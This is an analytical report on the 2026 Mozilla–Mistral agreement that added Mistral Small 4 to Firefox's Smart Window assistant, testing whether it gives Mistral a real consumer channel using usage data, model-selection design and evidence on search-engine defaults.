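# Firefox as a consumer channel for Mistral and European sovereign AI

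## The companies, the browser assistant and the September 2026 agreement

Mozilla makes Firefox, a free web browser, and Mistral is a French company that trains AI models. On 16 September 2026 the two announced that one of Mistral's models, Mistral Small 4, would run in Smart Window, an optional AI assistant inside Firefox. Mistral sells mostly to businesses, so some commentators saw the deal as giving it a mass consumer channel, a regular way to get its product to individuals. They also saw it as bringing "sovereign AI" to ordinary users. People dispute the term's exact meaning, but it is roughly AI that a country, institution or person can use and control without depending on a foreign party's permission. How accurate either reading is depends largely on what Smart Window does and what the two companies agreed.

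The Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, owns Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox and whose chief executive is Anthony Enzor-DeMeo. Firefox came out in November 2004. Its main rivals are Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Apple's Safari, all owned by much larger firms. Mozilla has long presented its independence from those firms as a reason to use its browser. Its other ventures include the email program Thunderbird, the AI company Mozilla.ai and an investment arm, according to a profile that Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, published when it began working with Mozilla.

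Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Mensch runs it. The company sells access to its language models, tools for building software on them, computing capacity, and help adapting a model to a customer's own data. In its announcement of the Firefox deal, Mistral wrote that "we traditionally focus on serving the enterprise". This fits the customers it features on its website, which are the chip-making equipment manufacturer ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the bank HSBC and the oil company TotalEnergies.

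### Open weights and inference

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker adjusts during training. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion of them. It is an open-weight model, meaning that Mistral publishes all its weights, so anyone with powerful enough computers can download it, run it and train it further for a special purpose. Google's Gemini models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through Google's services.

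Open weights fall short of open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *Under the hood*, an account of how its engineers picked a model for an earlier feature, says they preferred open source but "had to settle for open weights" because the makers of the candidate models had not released their training code or data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a technical listing, lists the newer model's training data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore run and alter Mistral Small 4 but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Mozilla and Mistral nonetheless used the words "open source" freely in September.

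Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Training is a large cost that comes before release, whereas inference uses computing power for every request. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Shake to Summarize, the feature that Mozilla's engineers were writing about, summarises a web page when an iPhone user shakes the phone. It launched in September 2025 on an earlier version of Mistral Small. In November 2025 that model cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. An average web page is about 2,000 tokens long, so reading some 5,000 pages cost a dollar. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost three times as much to read a page and about eight times as much to write the summary. Mozilla bore the whole cost and did not charge users.

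So some iPhone users were already using a Mistral model in Firefox a year before the partnership. On an iPhone 15 Pro or later with recent software, Apple's own AI writes the summaries instead, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*.

### What a user does in Smart Window

Smart Window is a third kind of Firefox window, alongside the ordinary one (which Mozilla calls Classic) and the Private one. It works only on desktop computers and requires users to sign in with a Mozilla account. Its chat assistant can use the current page, other open tabs and the browsing history. Firefox's older chatbot sidebar connects to ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, but those chatbots cannot see tabs or history.

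Suppose someone shopping for headphones has six shops and review sites open. The shopper clicks the Ask button and types "Compare the headphones I have open", a prompt from Mozilla's user guide, *Get started with Smart Window*. The shopper can also type @ to pick particular tabs, or add a criterion such as price. Firefox sends the question to Mozilla's servers with the page titles, addresses and text it needs. Mozilla passes all this to the supplier of the model the shopper has chosen, and the supplier sees a request from Mozilla rather than from a named person. The comparison appears in a sidebar next to the shop's page. If the tabs lack a fact, such as a recent price change, the assistant looks it up through Exa, a search company that works with Mozilla. Afterwards the shopper can ask the assistant to close the headphone tabs, and a week later can ask it to list the ones from last week.

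Mozilla evidently regards shopping as a central use. Its product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, quotes a tester who liked that the chat could explain the differences between products while the web page showed them. Dotson (2026) describes a similar case in *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant*, in which a buyer of computer parts leaves a dozen tabs open, goes to lunch and comes back to a mess.

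The assistant cannot click buttons, fill in forms, or book or buy anything, and it has no access to passwords, payment details or Private windows. Mozilla sets a daily limit on chats, taking into account the cost of running the models. An optional feature, Memories, lets Firefox build up notes on a user's habits from chats and browsing, which it stores on the user's own computer and uses to tailor answers. It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* reports that the boxes allowing this learning were already ticked during set-up of the beta.

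### From AI Window to Firefox 155

Mozilla first described the assistant on 13 November 2025, under the name AI Window. It would be off by default, and people could join a waitlist to test it, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mozilla Introduces Opt-In ‘AI Window’ in Firefox as Browser AI Race Intensifies*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Firefox Enters AI Browser Race With New Opt-In Mode* reported that Mozilla also promised a choice of AI models but had not yet said which ones.

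By May 2026 the feature was called Smart Window and was in beta, a public but unfinished version, for some users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150 or newer. In August, Mozilla's *Smart Window* reported that testers were increasingly using the feature in their everyday browsing, which had led the company to expand it beyond chat. The same post introduced the Exa searches, suggested tab groups and picture previews of pages in the history. Smart Window still worked only in English and in those two countries.

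France came next, with Firefox 155 on 1 September. Mozilla's *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026) describes Smart Window as available to "all users in the USA, Canada, and France", but as part of a progressive rollout, so some people would have seen it before others. French access began fifteen days before the Mistral announcement. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported on the day of the release that users could choose between models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, none of which is French.

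Mozilla launched the assistant in France two weeks before it released the Mistral model, but some of the coverage reversed the order. Rakt (2026), in *L’IA française de Mistral est désormais intégrée à Mozilla Firefox*, wrote that the partnership allowed Mozilla to launch the assistant in France, which the dates contradict. The two events were still linked. Mozilla's *Firefox 155 release information*, a planning page for its support volunteers that was already online by 7 September, has a single entry for "Smart window expansion to France and Mistral update", so Mozilla was preparing the two together. It is unclear whether Mozilla would have gone to France first without Mistral.

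### What the companies announced

Mozilla wrote on 16 September that Mistral Small 4 was becoming "a new AI model for Smart Window users in the US and Canada", and that it was also extending beta access and French-language support to Firefox users in France. Users in all three countries could still pick other models. France was the first new market with official support for French, and more of Europe would follow later in the year.

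The main reason Mozilla gave for choosing Mistral Small 4, after evaluating it in Smart Window, was its command of several languages, which Mozilla called "an important part of the fit". That is plausible for a company about to expand beyond the English-speaking market, but Mozilla published no scores with it. Its engineers had disclosed more about the iPhone feature. They had several models summarise the same web pages and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the summaries for coherence, accuracy, relevance and fluency. Gemini consistently led on quality, but Mozilla chose Mistral Small because it was roughly level with Gemini on pages of ordinary length, just as fast and far cheaper. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* also lists cost among the factors the company considers for Smart Window. Cost may well have counted in Mistral's favour again, although Mozilla did not mention it in September.

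Mistral published its own announcement the same day, and the two texts differ on several points.

| | Mozilla | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral Small 4 | "Mistral models", none named |
| Mistral's role | One new model among several | Smart Window is "now powered by Mistral models" |
| First countries | New model in the US and Canada; beta access and French-language support in France | France and North America |
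| Next countries | More of Europe, later in 2026 | The UK and Germany, expected later in 2026 |
| "Sovereign AI" | Phrase absent | One of four reasons why the deal matters |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. Someone who read only that Smart Window is "now powered by Mistral models" would conclude that Mistral had taken over the whole assistant. Two sentences later, the text says more cautiously that Mistral "will help power" it. The stronger version spread further. The French news agency AFP led with it, and the finance site Boursorama ran the story as *Mistral va alimenter l'assistant IA du moteur de recherche Firefox* (2026), a headline that also wrongly calls Firefox a search engine. Mozilla's description is the better guide, because Mozilla operates the product and the settings offer models from other companies. The text on Mistral's website names both companies as authors,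 so Mozilla also put its name to the looser wording, and the difference should not be read as a dispute between them.

Mozilla's sentence is oddly worded about France. It connects the new model with the United States and Canada, but connects France only with access and language. In *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*, Belfiore (2026) made the same distinction, writing that Mistral was becoming the recommended option in the two North American countries while France gained official access. Mistral explicitly included France among the places where it would help power the assistant. In *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, Rudra (2026) also reported that the model was available in all three countries. Most likely, French users could choose Mistral from the start, and Mozilla's sentence describes how it presented the model in each market.

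Rudra also noticed that Mistral and Mozilla described the next countries differently. Mistral's statement is more specific than Mozilla's but no firmer, since Mistral wrote only that the UK and Germany were "expected to follow". Mozilla, which decides where Smart Window launches, did not commit to any country by name.

### What they left out

Neither announcement contains any commercial terms. The most important omission is who pays whom. Mozilla may pay Mistral for inference, as any business customer would. Mistral may have offered a discount, or even paid for its place in the menu, as search engines pay browser makers to send them users. The first arrangement would make Mozilla one more corporate client, while in the last Mistral would be buying access to consumers.

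The companies also did not say how long the agreement will last. Under its general rule for Smart Window, Mozilla may remove models at any time, and the companies have not said whether Mistral negotiated an exception.

Mozilla clearly did not promise Mistral exclusivity, since it still offers rival models. Mistral could have agreed to stay out of other browsers, but such a promise would have limited effect. The weights of Mistral Small 4 are public, so another browser maker could run the model on its own servers without a partnership.

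Mistral wrote that it is tuning its models on regional languages and dialects, but neither company said whether Firefox uses a specially tuned version or the same Mistral Small 4 that anyone can download. They also did not say who operates the servers that run the model for Smart Window, or what country those servers are in.

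## What commentators claimed, and whether Mistral lacked a consumer outlet

On the day the deal was announced, the outlet RuntimeWire made the fullest case for it as a consumer channel and a way to distribute sovereign AI. This was an interpretation, written before anyone could have measured how many people would use the model.

Much of what commentators claimed was already in the companies' own texts. Mistral wrote that working with partners like Firefox lets it "extend beyond businesses and reach their consumers worldwide", and presented this as putting sovereign AI in everyone's hands. Mozilla described a European AI company "reaching people through an independent browser".

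Most of the press repeated this without arguing for it. In France, Rakt and an article on the developer site Developpez.com, *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*, summarised the agreement, while AFP kept to Mistral's wording. Belfiore added a small judgement in his headline, calling the French-language launch a European first for Mistral, but he attributed the larger idea, that the deal offers an alternative to the big technology groups, to the two companies. The headline of *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (2026), from the Japanese software site 窓の杜, also calls the model an AI option that does not depend on Big Tech, but does not attribute that description to the companies.

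Rudra, who had tried Smart Window during its North American beta, was the one who gave readers a verdict. He treated "sovereign AI reaching consumers" as Mistral's pitch and did not adopt it. He said people should care about the feature if they want help with research without the trouble of setting up a tool themselves. His recommendation is based on convenience and would apply equally well to an American model.

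The consumer-channel reading seems to have drawn little signed criticism, perhaps because so few writers argued for it at any length.

### The argument in five premises

Written out as steps, the reading needs all of the following to be true:

1. Mistral lacked a direct way to reach consumers.
2. Firefox puts Mistral's model in front of people.
3. Those people are numerous.
4. Their use of the model benefits Mistral.
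5. This advances European sovereign AI.

Premises 2 to 4 must all hold for Mistral's business to benefit much. A prominent place in a product that few people open is worth little, and so is heavy use that brings Mistral neither money nor recognition. Premise 5 depends less on the others, since someone could value Europeans using a European model even if Mistral earned nothing from it. Later sections test all four premises.

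Premise 1 determines how much the deal changed. Firefox filled a gap if Mistral had no consumer outlet of its own; otherwise it is an additional outlet, and the existing one's record is some evidence of how much demand there is.

### Owned and borrowed channels

A supplier owns a channel when it runs the product that people open, such as a phone app, and borrows one when its model works inside another company's product, such as a browser. Mozilla described a borrowed channel when it wrote that Mistral "can reach Firefox users without owning the browser". Mistral acknowledged the same arrangement when it referred to reaching "their consumers", meaning its partners' consumers.

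Mistral's own assistant, called Le Chat until May 2026 and Vibe since then, is a channel of the first kind. When someone uses Mistral Small 4 in Firefox, Mozilla makes most of the decisions.

| | Le Chat, now Vibe | Smart Window |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account the user signs in to | Mistral's | Mozilla's |
| Which models are on offer | Mistral's | Mistral's and its rivals', from a list Mozilla draws up |
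| Who sets the limits on use | Mistral | Mozilla |
| Who can withdraw a Mistral model | Mistral | Mozilla, at any time |

A supplier can also lose its place in a channel it doesn't own. Rudra reported that Mistral Small 4 replaced OpenAI's model in one category of Smart Window's menu, and another model could replace Mistral's in the same way. The drawback of an owned channel is that the supplier has to attract and keep every user itself.

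### Le Chat's record

The first premise, that Mistral lacked a consumer outlet, is false as stated. Mistral released Le Chat on 26 February 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral Vibe*, more than two and a half years before the Firefox deal. It is much more accurate to say that Mistral had a consumer outlet, but its audience was small and the company was steering it towards people at work.

Le Chat worked only in a web browser at first, according to Verdict. Mistral relaunched it on 6 February 2025 with apps for iPhone and Android. The apps passed a million downloads in 13 days, according to eWeek's *Mistral AI’s Le Chat App Surpasses 1M Downloads in 13 Days*. Mensch told the newspaper *Le Parisien* that this confirmed "we can offer a popular AI" that meets the needs of "the widest audience". Mistral's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), in force from 7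 April, governs an individual's "personal use" of Le Chat and sends business customers to a separate contract. So when Mistral wrote in September that it "traditionally" focuses on the enterprise, it was describing its priorities, not saying that it had never had a consumer product.

President Emmanuel Macron helped Le Chat's launch by publicly encouraging people to use it instead of ChatGPT shortly before an AI summit in Paris (Deda, 2026, *The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant for search*). Le Chat became the most downloaded free app in France's App Store.

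Deda, who works for the marketing-software company SE Ranking, also has the best evidence on what happened next. When someone clicks a link in a chatbot's answer, the website they land on can record which chatbot sent them. SE Ranking collected these records from 101,574 websites between January 2025 and May 2026. In France, Mistral's share of all visits to the sites rose from 0.0001% in January 2025 to 0.0045% in March, then fell to 0.0006% in August. By January 2026 it had recovered to 0.0024%, a little over half the 2025 peak, and it stayed at roughly that level until May. Mistral's share across the EU followed the same pattern but was lower.

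These figures are a rough guide to use, because a person who asks Le Chat to draft a letter clicks on no links and so isn't counted. Part of the recovery may also come from a research mode that Mistral added in July 2025, which searches many web pages and gives people more links to click. But a fall of 87% within five months is too large to be noise, and it fits Deda's explanation that many people tried the app out of curiosity and left.

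### Free Mobile's 15.5 million subscribers

Mistral had also reached consumers through another company's large customer base before. From 10 February 2025, the French mobile operator Free, part of the Iliad group, offered its customers a free year of Le Chat Pro, the paid version. RCR Wireless' *Orange and Mistral AI partner on European AI push* reported that Free was the first French operator to include an AI assistant in all its mobile plans, and that Free's 15.5 million subscribers would get the free year.

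To get the offer, subscribers had to sign up through their account page by 10 August 2025 and could not already be paying Mistral, Mobile Europe reported. After twelve months the price went up to €17.99 a month. The 15.5 million figure therefore counts the people entitled to the offer, and the number who took it up is unknown.

The offer made a free premium assistant available to 15.5 million people from February to August 2025, yet Deda measured a fall in visits from Mistral in France between March and August. This rough comparison is a warning about Firefox, where far more people will again have access to the model than use it.

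The Free offer was still more valuable to Mistral in one respect. Free's customers who signed up used Le Chat itself, under Mistral's name, and could become paying subscribers when their free year ended. Someone who picks Mistral in Smart Window stays inside Firefox and needs no Mistral account. The last of the free years ended around August 2026, a month before the Firefox announcement.

Some of Mistral's other arrangements serve professional or government customers, though they resemble consumer channels. Orange, another French operator, offered Le Chat as an option on its Mobile Pro plans, which are for professional customers. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a plan to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the eventual aim of making Le Chat available to all 5.7 million public servants in France. That would be far larger than anything Mistral has done with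 consumers, but the state would be the customer. Firefox's page summaries for iPhone are closer to the Smart Window deal, since they also brought a Mistral model to consumers through another company's product.

### How many people use Mistral's assistant

Mistral has not published a user count for Le Chat or Vibe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their average monthly EU users every six months, and it imposes stricter duties on those with 45 million or more. In its legal notice, Mistral states only that its average is below 45 million, so the actual number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

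The website Komo credits Vibe with "on the order of 45 million monthly active users", apparently by mistaking the legal threshold for Mistral's own figure. Other estimates make that number very hard to believe. AppGoblin's tracking page, *Le Chat by Mistral AI*, put total Android installs at 1.22 million in December 2025, up from 357,200 in mid-February, with about 61,600 added in the latest month. The blog of Panto, a software vendor, estimates that Mistral's website had 10.8 million desktop visits in March 2026. One person can account for many visits, and some visitors will have been developers or corporate buyers. An assistant with 45 million monthly users would have far more installs or visits than this. An audience in the low millions would fit both estimates, although neither counts users.

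Rankings also suggest a modest audience for Le Chat. In February 2026, Similarweb ranked its Android app 885th by use in Germany and 102nd among productivity apps there. Germany matters to the Firefox deal because Mistral expects Smart Window to reach the country by the end of the year. In Deda's data for January to May 2026, Mistral sent 0.24% of the visits that websites in the EU received from AI tools and 0.85% in France, ranking sixth in both. By comparison, OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

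France is clearly Mistral's best market, and Deda offers several reasons. A partnership with AFP gives the chatbot access to a large archive of French-language news, the French government has adopted it, and Google has held back some of its AI search features in the country. The first two advantages do not carry over easily to other countries. If they explain Mistral's popularity in France, Firefox could matter more to the company where it lacks such advantages.

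### The turn towards work and code

On 28 May 2026 Mistral renamed its assistant from Le Chat to Vibe. The change applies to the whole product, and Mistral told existing users in *Le Chat is now Vibe* that their address, login and conversations would stay the same. Until then, Vibe had been the name of Mistral's coding tool, as The Decoder noted in *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe*.

Ordinary people can still use Vibe. Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) lists phone apps, a free plan for "quick answers and simple everyday tasks" and a Pro plan at $14.99 a month. But the new features are for offices and programmers: Work Mode searches a company's email, Slack and SharePoint and drafts reports or board presentations, and Code Mode writes and edits software. Mistral said in a footnote that it would "soon" withdraw Chat mode, the plain question-and-answer format Le Chat was known for, and move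 saved conversations to Work Mode. In *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*, Futurum Group still called Le Chat a "consumer and enterprise assistant", but judged that Mistral was increasingly positioning itself as an enterprise platform.

This is the best support for the first premise. A company that is turning its own assistant into a work tool may be glad to have someone else serve consumers who only want help with everyday tasks, such as comparing headphones. Mistral has not described the Firefox deal in those terms, but if that was its thinking, reaching consumers through Mozilla would be cheaper than building and advertising a mass-market product.

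Mistral had an opportunity to attract consumers that summer. By Deda's figures, searches for "Mistral AI" in France had jumped from about 47,500 in March 2026 to 246,000 in April and had stayed above 200,000. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, a joke about an imaginary Mistral model called Le Chaton Fat ("the fat kitten") became one of the most discussed subjects on X, in France and abroad. Lellouche (2026) explained in *Le Chaton Fat* that the model did not exist and that the test results showing it ahead of Claude Mythos, a leading American model from Anthropic, were part of the joke.

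It was free publicity on a scale that few business suppliers get. *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mensch used the publicity to announce a new open-weight model for the summer, with early access in July. It is unknown how many of the people sharing the joke went on to try Vibe. On 6 October, Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Mistral Studio, its platform for developers. It nicknamed the model "le Chonk", internet slang for a fat animal and apparently a nod to the kitten.

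Vibe has moved further in the same direction since the Firefox deal. In November Mistral released a desktop app for Mac and Windows. *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's Codex app, a tool for programmers. By early December Mistral was advertising Vibe, formerly Le Chat, on its website as "The coding agent for chonky codebases."

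## Whether Mistral is the default, the recommended or an optional model

The second premise is that Firefox presents Mistral's model to people. How much they use it as a result depends on which of four positions the model holds.

An exclusive model is the only one a product offers. Mistral already had roughly this position in Firefox's page summaries for iPhone, where Mozilla chose only Mistral Small. A default model runs unless the user picks another. Brave, a rival browser, gave an older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, roughly this position in its assistant, Leo. Mistral's *Brave* (2026) describes it as the "primary model" for both free and paying users. A recommended model is one the product suggests but the user must still accept. A merely available model is one the user must pick from the list without a suggestion.

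To illustrate how much this matters, suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant with three models. Suppose also that 400 of them already have a favourite, which is Mistral for 100 of them, and the other 600 don't mind which model they get.

| Mistral's position | What the 600 undecided people do | Mistral's users |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Use Mistral, like everyone else | 1,000 |
| Default | Leave the setting alone | 700 |
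| Recommended | Half follow the advice, the rest split evenly between the three models | 500 |
| Merely available | Split evenly between the three models | 300 |
| Merely available, with a rival recommended | Half follow the advice, the rest split evenly | 200 |

The same 100 people prefer Mistral in every row. Mistral's position only affects the choices of people without a strong preference, so it matters most when few people have one.

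### The selection screen

A new user of Smart Window signs in, accepts the terms and then has to choose a model. Mozilla sorts the models into three categories. The table gives Mozilla's descriptions from May 2026, the models it offered then, and the line-up after the Mistral deal as Rudra reported it.

| Category | Mozilla's description | Model in May | Maker after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Quick, short answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Google |
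| Flexible | A solid fit for most needs, simple or complex | Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | Alibaba |
| Personalized | The most tailored answers | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Mistral |

Mozilla assigns these labels after comparing the models, to help people who don't know how the models differ. Gemini became "Fast" because it answered more briefly and quickly than the others. OpenAI's model became "Personalized" because it used Memories, Firefox's notes on a user's habits, more often than the others did, though all the models can use them.

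The "Personalized" label suits Mistral poorly. Mozilla chose Mistral Small 4 partly because it handles several languages well, but none of the three labels refers to language, so a French speaker choosing by label has no particular reason to pick it. "Personalized" also appeals most to people who are happy for Firefox to learn from their browsing, but someone who wants a European model for privacy may well have turned Memories off.

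The labels seem to matter more than the makers' names. When OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried the beta in March, the selection screen showed only the labels, and users had to look in the settings to learn which models they stood for. Mozilla's developers then added the makers' names to both the screen and the settings. Even so, a tester for It's FOSS, using a later version of Firefox, chose "Personal" (as the category was then called) without noticing that the model came from OpenAI, and went into the settings to change it. If a software reviewer can miss the maker's name, many other people will too, so some of Mistral's users in Firefox may not know they are using it.

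### What Mozilla preselects and what it recommends

Mozilla's support pages mention no preselected model in any country. Users must choose a model when they first open Smart Window, and Mozilla promises "no defaults you didn't choose" on its product page. Windows Report's *Early first look* found the same required choice in a test version. A Mozilla employee posting as bkidane told users in *What's new in Smart Window* that their requests go to "whichever model provider you picked".

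France appears to follow the same rule. Mozilla's public work ticket *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155* covers the help page changes for Mistral and the French launch, and it contains no separate arrangement for French users. A volunteer had finished the French translation by 10 August, so Mozilla had chosen Mistral at least five weeks before the announcement.

It is harder to tell what "recommended" means. Belfiore applied the word to the United States and Canada, but Mozilla's announcement used it only in a general argument about competition, without naming a country or explaining what the recommendation involves. It could be a badge on the selection screen, first place in the list or a line of advice on a help page. These would have very different effects, since everyone who sets up Smart Window sees the selection screen and few people read help pages.

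In May, the help page advised users without a preference to choose Flexible, which used Alibaba's Qwen. If Mozilla kept that advice after Mistral took over Personalized, it was still directing undecided users, who are the most likely to follow a recommendation, to a Chinese model while recommending a French one in its announcement.

If Belfiore is right, Mistral also has a stronger position in North America than in France. That would be odd for a deal that Mistral promoted as sovereign AI, although French users are more likely to recognise the name without Mozilla's help.

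### Whether OpenAI's model is still there

Mistral Small 4 almost certainly replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in Smart Window's built-in list of models. Rudra wrote that it replaced OpenAI's model in the Personalized category, but also that "the other models are still available", which probably refers to Google's and Alibaba's. Smart Window had three models before the deal. Eight days after the announcement, Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) again reported three, and Mozilla's product page still listed three in November. If Mozilla had added Mistral without removing a model, there would be four. Mozilla says people can choose from "a multitude of other AI models", which overstates the choice if it means only the two other built-in models and not those that users connect themselves.

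It is unclear whether the swap automatically moved people who had already chosen Personalized to Mistral's model or whether Mozilla asked them to choose again. Mozilla's test code for Smart Window, written before Mistral joined, records a user's choice as a number, with OpenAI's model as number 3. It also fetches the list of models from a remote source, which would let Mozilla change the list without releasing a new version of Firefox. If Mozilla gave number 3 to Mistral, everyone who had chosen Personalized would have moved from OpenAI's model to Mistral's without doing anything, and Mistral would in effect be their default.

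### Other ways to use Mistral in Firefox

Mistral was in Firefox on desktop computers before September, in the older chatbot sidebar. Mozilla's *AI on your terms* lists four services that users can turn on there: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and "Le Chat Mistral". Another Mozilla help page lists Copilot but not Mistral. The sidebar is for people who already trust or pay for a particular chatbot. Mistral is only an option there, but someone who picks it uses Mistral's own assistant rather than Mozilla's.

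Smart Window users can also ignore Mozilla's list and connect a model of their own. They need an endpoint, which is an address where a program can send requests to a model, and it must accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* describes two routes:

1. For a remote model, the user opens an account with a service such as OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies. The user creates a key (a password for programs), chooses a model and copies the details into Firefox's settings.
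2. For a local model, the user runs a program such as Ollama or Lemonade Server on their own computer and points Firefox to it.

Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with a model at the user's own endpoint, and says the option is for people who know these tools. Under Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, requests to such an endpoint do not pass through Mozilla's servers. If the endpoint is a remote service, its supplier therefore no longer sees the requests as coming from Mozilla.

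In principle, this route lets users choose other models. Former users of gpt-oss-120B can go back to it, because OpenAI publishes the weights and other companies run it. Enthusiasts could also have connected a Mistral model this way before the deal. But few people will open an account and copy a key to change a browser assistant, so Mistral's gain in September was a place on the short list that everyone sees.

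### What web search shows about defaults

Companies have fought over the default search engine in browsers for two decades, which has produced good evidence on what a default is worth.

Firefox's switch from Google to Yahoo was a natural experiment in the effect of defaults. In November 2014 Mozilla announced a five-year agreement to make Yahoo the default search engine in the United States. The change arrived with Firefox 34 in December, and users could reverse it in the settings. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, compared Americans on Firefox 34 with those still on Firefox 33. Yahoo had about 29% of searches on the new version and about 10% on the old one, so the default roughly tripled its share, though most searches on Firefox 34 still went to Google. Early updaters may not be typical, but they would have to be very unusual to explain a gap that large.

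Mozilla ended its agreement with Yahoo early, in November 2017, and made Google the default search engine in the United States again. Mitchell Baker, who led Mozilla during the later antitrust case against Google, testified that Yahoo's search had not been good enough and that Firefox users expected Google.

In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default. He found that about half of American searches went through browsers and devices covered by Google's contracts. Microsoft's Bing had about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, far above its share elsewhere. Google had estimated in 2020 that it would lose between 60% and 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there.

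Neither of the last two figures isolates the effect of the default. People who dislike Bing can leave Edge for Chrome, so those who remain probably like Bing more than average. Google's estimate was a forecast it made while deciding how much to pay Apple.

Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a field experiment to separate the reasons why people stay with Google. They divided desktop computer users at random into groups:

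- They made some Google users choose actively between search engines. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points.
- They paid others to use Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33% wanted to continue with it afterwards.
- For another group they changed the default from Google to Bing. Many never changed it back, which the researchers put down to lasting inattention.

The effort of switching explained little of Google's lead. Most people picked Google when asked, partly because they had underestimated Bing, and many would accept whichever engine someone else had set as the default.

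### What carries over to Smart Window

The Yahoo and Edge figures show what happens when people do nothing. Smart Window requires everyone to choose a model at the start, so these figures would greatly overstate how many people will use Mistral. The active-choice group is a closer match, and its result is discouraging for a challenger.

A label or a recommendation could sway many more people than the search experiment suggests. Nearly everyone in the experiment knew Google and had used it for years, but few people have a settled preference between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4. The makers' reputations could also matter to people who notice them, which would help Google in most places and perhaps Mistral in France.

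Inattention probably keeps people on the first model they choose, much as it keeps them on their search engine. To try Mistral, someone who picked Qwen in May has to open the settings, find AI controls, open the Smart Window settings and change the assistant model. This takes less than a minute, as does changing a search engine. Mistral's best prospects are therefore people who set up Smart Window after the model arrived, including future users in countries where Mozilla hasn't launched it yet.

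The result for people paid to try Bing is more encouraging for Mistral, since it suggests the effect of a recommendation can last if it gets people to try something. But those people could compare Bing with a search engine they knew well. Someone who picks Mistral on the first day and never tries another model has nothing to compare it with, and may stay out of habit or blame the whole assistant for a poor answer.

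People also open Smart Window on purpose, whereas they encounter the default search engine whenever they type in the address bar. Those who seek out a beta AI feature are probably more interested in AI than most people and more likely to have a favourite model, which would weaken the effect of any recommendation.

This difference can fade when people make Smart Window their default window, an option Mozilla has offered since Firefox 151.0.2. Smart Window then opens whenever they start the browser or follow a link from another program, and its New Tab page has a single box for web addresses, searches and questions to the assistant. These users no longer make a separate decision to use AI each time. Their initial choice of model works much like a search default, because that model may answer questions they would otherwise have put to a search engine.

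### Free choice and a favoured supplier

Mozilla justifies Smart Window by arguing that people should be able to choose their AI. In *AI on your terms* it criticised browsers that build in a single model, because this "can restrict flexibility and concentrate data sharing". That principle limits what Mozilla can offer Mistral, since the placement is worth less as a channel the easier it is to pick a rival and the more evenly Mozilla presents the options. Making Mistral the default would bring it far more users, but Mozilla could then no longer promise "no defaults you didn't choose".

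Mozilla replies that it "can integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice". This is true. In the invented example, a recommendation raised Mistral's users from 300 to 500 without removing any option. People with a favourite model can still choose it, and people without one have to be given some model. But a recommendation helps Mistral only if it changes what some people pick, so Mozilla cannot favour Mistral without affecting competition between models.

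Mozilla also shapes the choice by deciding which three models to list and what to call them. Those decisions affected anyone who preferred OpenAI's model in September. Some curation is unavoidable, since Mozilla has to test the models and consider what they cost to run, and a list of fifty would be useless to most people.

Mozilla does not apply the same principle to web search in Firefox, where it accepts money from Google to make Google the default and relies on users being able to change the setting. It could treat Mistral the same way by preselecting its model in France and leaving the other two a click away. Users would keep every option they have now, but evidence from search suggests many would never use the other two.

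## How many people the arrangement can reach

About 200 million people use Firefox each month, but most of them probably live in countries where Mozilla hasn't launched Smart Window, and many of the rest will never turn it on. The third premise, that Mistral gains a large audience, therefore depends on how many people use Smart Window's assistant. Mozilla publishes usage figures for Firefox but has given none for Smart Window.

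### Firefox's users and its share of browsing

*A Browser's Perspective*, a Mozilla talk to internet engineers in Vienna, put Firefox at roughly 200 million monthly active users in July (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026). Mozilla's page for advertisers gives the figure as "210M+". A chart that Mozilla (2026) published in January shows combined desktop and mobile use staying close to 200 million from 2021 onwards.

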